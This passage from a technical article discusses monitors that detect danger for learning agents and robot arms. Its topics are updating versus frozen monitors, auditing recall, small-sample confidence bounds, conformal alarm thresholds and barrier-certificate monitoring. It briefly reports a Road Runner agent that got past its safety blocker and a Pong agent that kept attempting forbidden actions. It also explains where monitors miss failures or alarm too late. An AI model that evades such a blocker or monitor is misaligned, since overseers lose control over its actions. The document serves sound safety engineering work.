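| Before the switch | 62% | 56% |
| Runs 1–10 after the switch | 53% | 53% |
| Runs 21–30 after the switch | 51% | 71% |
| All runs after the switch | 53.6% | 65.6% |

The frozen monitor did better than the updating one while the task stayed the same. It had just learned that task, and a handful of new outcomes mostly added noise to the updating monitor's weights. Updating also gave no protection in the first ten runs after the switch, which may matter most for a dangerous robot. The updating monitor did better later, and over all the runs after the switch it beat the frozen one for each of the four control networks.

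The gains were smaller in simulation, where the light, the objects, the camera position or the wear on the robot changed every 60 runs. The updating monitor ranked failures better than the frozen monitor on four of the five test suites, by 2 to 5 percentage points. On the fifth, which used a control network that Jadhav and colleagues had trained, it scored 0.8 points lower, a difference too small to be clear. Before the first change, it scored lower than the frozen monitor on four of the five suites, by up to 3.8 points.

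The false alarm rate stayed near the target overall, at 8% to 9% of successful runs. When the lighting and the objects changed together, it rose to between 19% and 37%, compared with 14% to 28% for the frozen monitor.

Restarting the monitor's learning after a change worked worse than continuing to update it. A monitor that retrained on recent runs whenever it detected a change was worse at ranking failures than the frozen monitor on every simulated suite. Resetting the updating monitor to its original weights exactly when each change occurred also lowered its score. Gradually giving old runs less weight made almost no difference, so the improvement came from accumulating outcomes.

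The monitor worked fairly well with imperfect labels in simulation, where removing half the outcomes or delivering them five runs late had no clear effect. On the physical robots' recordings, where outcomes were scarce, removing half lowered the score by 6 points. Reversing a fifth of the labels lowered the score everywhere. Jadhav and colleagues also simulated an alarm that stopped half of the flagged runs and hid their outcomes. This made little difference, but a blocker that stops every flagged action would hide far more outcomes.

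These tests don't include the hardest condition for a danger classifier, which is an agent that rarely fails. The robot arms failed in 12% to 26% of simulated runs under normal conditions. An agent with one catastrophe in a million steps might complete 1,000 runs without a failure. The totals would then carry the weight of about 632 successful runs, all pulling the score towards 0, against an anchor of 10. As a result, the monitor might gradually lose its ability to recognise danger.

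Designers could counter this by keeping a separate total for failures and never letting it fade. Jadhav and colleagues did not try that, but they tested a version whose totals began with the warm-up runs, including failed ones. It ranked failures about as well as the standard version, so keeping old failures does not necessarily stop a monitor from adapting to new conditions.

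## Checking whether the classifier still works

If an agent runs for a million steps without a catastrophe and its danger classifier rarely raises an alarm, the agent may have stayed well away from danger. It may also have come close several times and escaped by skill or luck, while the classifier labeled those states safe. The record looks the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the classifier would catch the next danger.

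Medical researchers have this problem with drug trials that report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. For a danger classifier, the equivalent questions are what share of real danger it catches and how much experience the clean record covers.

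### An audit in five steps

To start the audit, designers sort past catastrophes by kind, such as trips, slips and collisions, and keep a few whole ones of each kind out of training, along with some ordinary safe states. They must not use this test set for tuning either, because if they try ten versions of the classifier and keep the one that scores best on the set, its score is partly luck.

After every update, designers measure recall on the set separately for each kind of danger. If the set has 17 trips and 3 slips, a classifier that catches every trip but no slips still has 85% recall overall. Designers also need to check how often the classifier scores the danger states above the safe ones. If recall has dropped but this ranking hasn't got worse, danger may just have become rarer, in which case lowering the threshold is enough. If the ranking has got worse too, the classifier needs retraining.

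An alarm should count only if it comes in time. *RESCUE* (2026) compares when monitors for robot arms raise an alarm with how long the failure remains recoverable. In a simulator, designers can check whether an alarm came in time by restarting from the state where it sounded and handing control to their best recovery policy. If the recovery fails, the alarm probably came too late.

Old catastrophes can't show how the classifier handles new ones, so the third step is to provoke failures, in simulation if a real failure would do harm. Saunders and colleagues did this with the Pong agent that they had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, tampered with the controls of a simulated robot arm. They used six faults:

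- rotating its movement commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees
- combining the 90-degree rotation with a dead zone, in which small commands had no effect
- pushing its hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons

Failures provoked to test the classifier need to resemble the ones the agent might really have, because a classifier can catch every sabotaged run and still miss a hazard such as a wet floor.

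The fourth step is to count near misses and attempted catastrophes. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of intensive care guidelines, defines a near miss as an unplanned event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. The count should use a measurement independent of the classifier, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the tilt of a robot's body. When the classifier raises few alarms, the agent is probably safe if near misses are also rare, but the classifier is probably missing danger if they are common.

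Designers should not use a fixed ratio to convert near misses into expected accidents. The ratio of 300 near misses to 29 minor injuries and 1 major injury was only an estimate, although people often call it a law.

With a blocker, designers can count the catastrophes the agent attempts. The Pong agent attempted one about every 83 episodes, so 1,000 episodes would test its blocker only about 12 times. Many blocked actions are false alarms, so a person has to check a sample of them to estimate how many were real attempts.

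The last step is to compare the states the agent visits now with those in the classifier's training data. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use a novelty score that would suit this purpose. One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce its outputs on the training states. The score is the size of the difference between their outputs, which is small on familiar states and usually larger on unfamiliar ones. If more and more of the agent's states have high scores, recall on old catastrophes becomes a poor guide to how well the classifier will perform. Disagreement between several critics can give a similar warning.

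The comparison should cover whole runs as well as their starting points. In one test, a robot had to fold a rope into a pretzel shape. When Römer and colleagues rotated the rope around its own axis beforehand, the camera images did not show the change until the robot had put part of the rope down and the rope moved back towards its old position.

A state can have a high novelty score without being dangerous. In a block-sorting task, the novelty score alone flagged 92% of failed runs, but also 74% of successful ones. When the score is high, it makes sense to label some of the new states, but the score alone is a poor reason to stop the agent.

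### What small numbers can support

If the probability of a catastrophe in each episode is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 5% when p is 3/n, so after n episodes without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a given complication, provided n is above 30. A robot that completes 1,000 episodes without a fall may still have a true rate of 3 falls per 1,000 episodes. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million episodes without a fall.

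A classifier with recall r catches all of n held-out catastrophes with probability rⁿ. If r is 0.86 and n is 20, this probability is about 5%. Catching all 20 therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that recall is above about 86%, so the classifier may still miss one danger in seven.

| Held-out catastrophes caught | Observed recall | Lower limit on true recall (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 55% |
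| 19 of 20 | 95% | 78% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 100% | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 100% | 99% |

If the Pong blocker stopped all 12 attempts in 1,000 episodes, that would show a recall above 78%.

Tests on physical robots are often this small. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports that its monitor detected 15 of 18 failures in a packing task and the robot recovered from 13 of those. By the same calculation, the monitor's true recall could be as low as 62%, and the true share of failures both detected and recovered from could be as low as 50%. The stove monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* caught 8 of 11 failures, so its true recall could be as low as 44%.

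These limits hold only if the trials are independent. Twenty held-out states from four falls count as roughly four trials, so catching all 20 shows only that recall is above 47%. Similarly, suppose a robot completes 100 episodes on each of ten floors without falling, and whether it falls depends almost entirely on the floor. Those episodes count as ten independent trials, not 1,000, and up to 26% of floors could still make it fall. The limits also apply only to dangers like those in the test, so they don't cover a kind of catastrophe nobody has recorded.

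A bound on the catastrophe rate stops being valid when the policy changes, because the record behind it comes from earlier versions of the agent. In Road Runner, 10 million frames without a death would have put the death rate below 3 in 10 million. Once Saunders and colleagues' agent got past its blocker, its death rate was more than 10,000 times that bound. To bound the current agent's rate, designers have to freeze both the policy and the classifier, then start counting frames from zero.

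### Thresholds set from successful runs

An agent that rarely fails produces few catastrophes for testing but many successful runs. Römer and colleagues use successful runs to set the alarm thresholds of FIPER, which predicts failures in robots that learn by imitation and plan several actions ahead. At each step, FIPER computes the novelty score and samples many possible plans to measure how much they vary. It adds up each measure over recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds.

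Conformal prediction gives the simplest threshold with a guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate. Designers take the highest score from each of 50 successful runs, sort these scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the 46th. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 possible places in the order. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is just under 10%.

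A stricter limit on false alarms needs more runs. With ten runs, even a threshold at their highest value allows false alarms in 1 of 11 successful runs, or 9%. A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs, and a 1% limit needs at least 99. Römer and colleagues had ten runs for each of their two physical tasks and averaged their results over limits from 10% down to 1%. Ten runs can't guarantee most of those limits. They also trained the novelty score on the same runs that set the thresholds. They acknowledge that the strict guarantee requires separate runs, but report that using the same runs for both worked well.

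The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses, so an alarm that never sounds would satisfy it. A classifier with random outputs would also satisfy it and would still raise an alarm in about 10% of successful runs, so occasional alarms don't show that a classifier works.

Across five tasks, the two types of threshold that the guarantee covers caught 72% and 59% of failures, with false alarms in 16% and 13% of successful runs. These false alarm rates are well above the average limit of 5.5%. A likely reason is that most of the test runs used altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size, which the guarantee does not cover. A more sensitive threshold, which has no guarantee, caught 91% of failures and gave earlier warnings, but it raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs.

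*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) also sets a threshold from successful runs. Its score adds up how much a robot's successive plans contradict each other over the whole run. The low false alarm rate again holds only for runs like those used to set the threshold. Römer and colleagues tested scores that add up over the whole run and found that they detected failures late, and mostly because failed runs last longer. A simple timer would also separate many failed runs from successful ones, but too late to help, so an auditor should check when the alarms came.

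While an agent is still learning, designers have to set the thresholds again whenever its behaviour changes. This takes fairly little effort because successful runs are easy to collect.

### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

Repeated checks eventually produce a false alarm. If an auditor runs a new test after each of 14 updates, and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 50%. Cao and colleagues avoid this build-up within an episode by using a test whose limit on false alarms holds even if the auditor looks at the result after every step and stops at any time.

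The test checks a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state a number of at least 0 and every unsafe state a number of at least 1. From any safe state, the expected value of B at the next step must be no higher than its current value. If these conditions hold, an agent that starts in a state where B is 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. But when a neural network learns B from data, the last condition may be false in some states, or may stop holding when the robot or its surroundings change.

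The monitor tests that condition by betting that B will rise. It starts each episode with 1 unit of imaginary money and updates it at every step:

new money = old money × (1 + λ · change in B)

The monitor sets the size of the bet, λ, before each step and keeps it small enough that the money can't fall below zero. If the certificate is correct, B does not rise on average, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The monitor raises an alarm if the money reaches 10 units, and the chance of this ever happening with a correct certificate is at most 10%.

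Suppose B rises from 0.05 to 0.2, falls back to 0.05 and rises to 0.2 again. Betting the maximum throughout would end with 4 units, because 0.2 is four times 0.05. Betting the maximum on both rises and nothing on the fall would end with 4 × 4 = 16 units and set off the alarm. The monitor can't predict when B will fall, so it follows the recent trend and stops betting when B has been falling.

Cao and colleagues tried this on the simulated robot arm, with three household tasks and the six faults. They counted the arm as unsafe if it left a box-shaped workspace, and an alarm made it stop and lock its joints. The arm left the workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the stop, and in 19 with it. In most of the exits that came without warning, the arm was outside the workspace after 35 to 39 steps, or about two seconds, before the monitor had enough evidence. The monitor raised no alarms in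 30 runs without a fault, which by the 3/n rule puts the false alarm rate below about 10%.

That setting made alarms faster by starting the threshold at 3.7 units and raising it to 10 by the end of an episode, but this increased the proven limit on false alarms from 10% to 27%. A constant threshold of 10 units keeps the limit at 10%, but with it the arm left the workspace in 40 of the 180 runs.

The guarantee assumes that the policy and the certificate stay fixed during an episode. It also covers each episode separately, so with a 10% limit, 100 episodes could produce ten false alarms on average. Like the thresholds from successful runs, it doesn't limit misses.

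An alarm means the certificate no longer fits what the robot does, which can happen without danger. With the 10-newton push, the arm never left the workspace, yet the alarm sounded in 15 of 30 runs. Such an alarm is still useful for an audit because it warns designers that a safety estimate may have become unreliable.

Designers can't apply this test directly to a danger classifier, because a rising output doesn't prove that the classifier is wrong. The probability of a catastrophe within the next five steps can correctly rise from 0 to 1 as an agent walks towards a cliff. The test works better for a safety critic with no discount factor, because a correct estimate of the probability of ever failing does not rise on average from one step to the next.

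### From symptom to repair

When an audit finds low recall, designers should first check that the alarm threshold still suits how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the agent has started attempting catastrophes again, designers can switch off its learning, as in the Pong experiment, to see whether continued updates are the cause.

Saved copies of earlier classifiers help distinguish the remaining causes. If an old copy recognises held-out catastrophes that the current version misses, the current version has forgotten them. If both versions recognise the old catastrophes but miss the same new failures, the agent has probably moved to states that neither version learned about. More than one cause can be present, so designers should repeat the audit after each repair.

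| Failure | Symptom | Test that isolates it | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Recall on held-out catastrophes is low from the start, especially for rare kinds, although training error is near zero | Train copies on a quarter, half and all of the catastrophes, and see whether held-out recall is still rising | Provoke more failures of the weakest kind in simulation |
| Forgetting | Recall on held-out catastrophes was high and falls over successive updates | Compare how a saved copy and the current version rank the same held-out states | Draw a fixed share of every batch from a permanent danger buffer |
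| Shift | Recall on old catastrophes stays high, but near misses without an alarm increase | Provoke failures in familiar and unfamiliar states, and compare recall | Label a new round of states that the current agent visits |
| Fear radius too short | The classifier flags nearly every catastrophe, but too late to prevent it | Restart the simulator at the moment of the alarm and let a recovery policy take over | Lengthen the radius to cover the time needed to stop or recover |
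| Fear radius too long | Alarms are frequent in ordinary states, and the agent earns little reward | Retrain on the same catastrophes with a shorter radius, and compare false alarms and reward | Shorten the radius, or give less weight to states far from the catastrophe |
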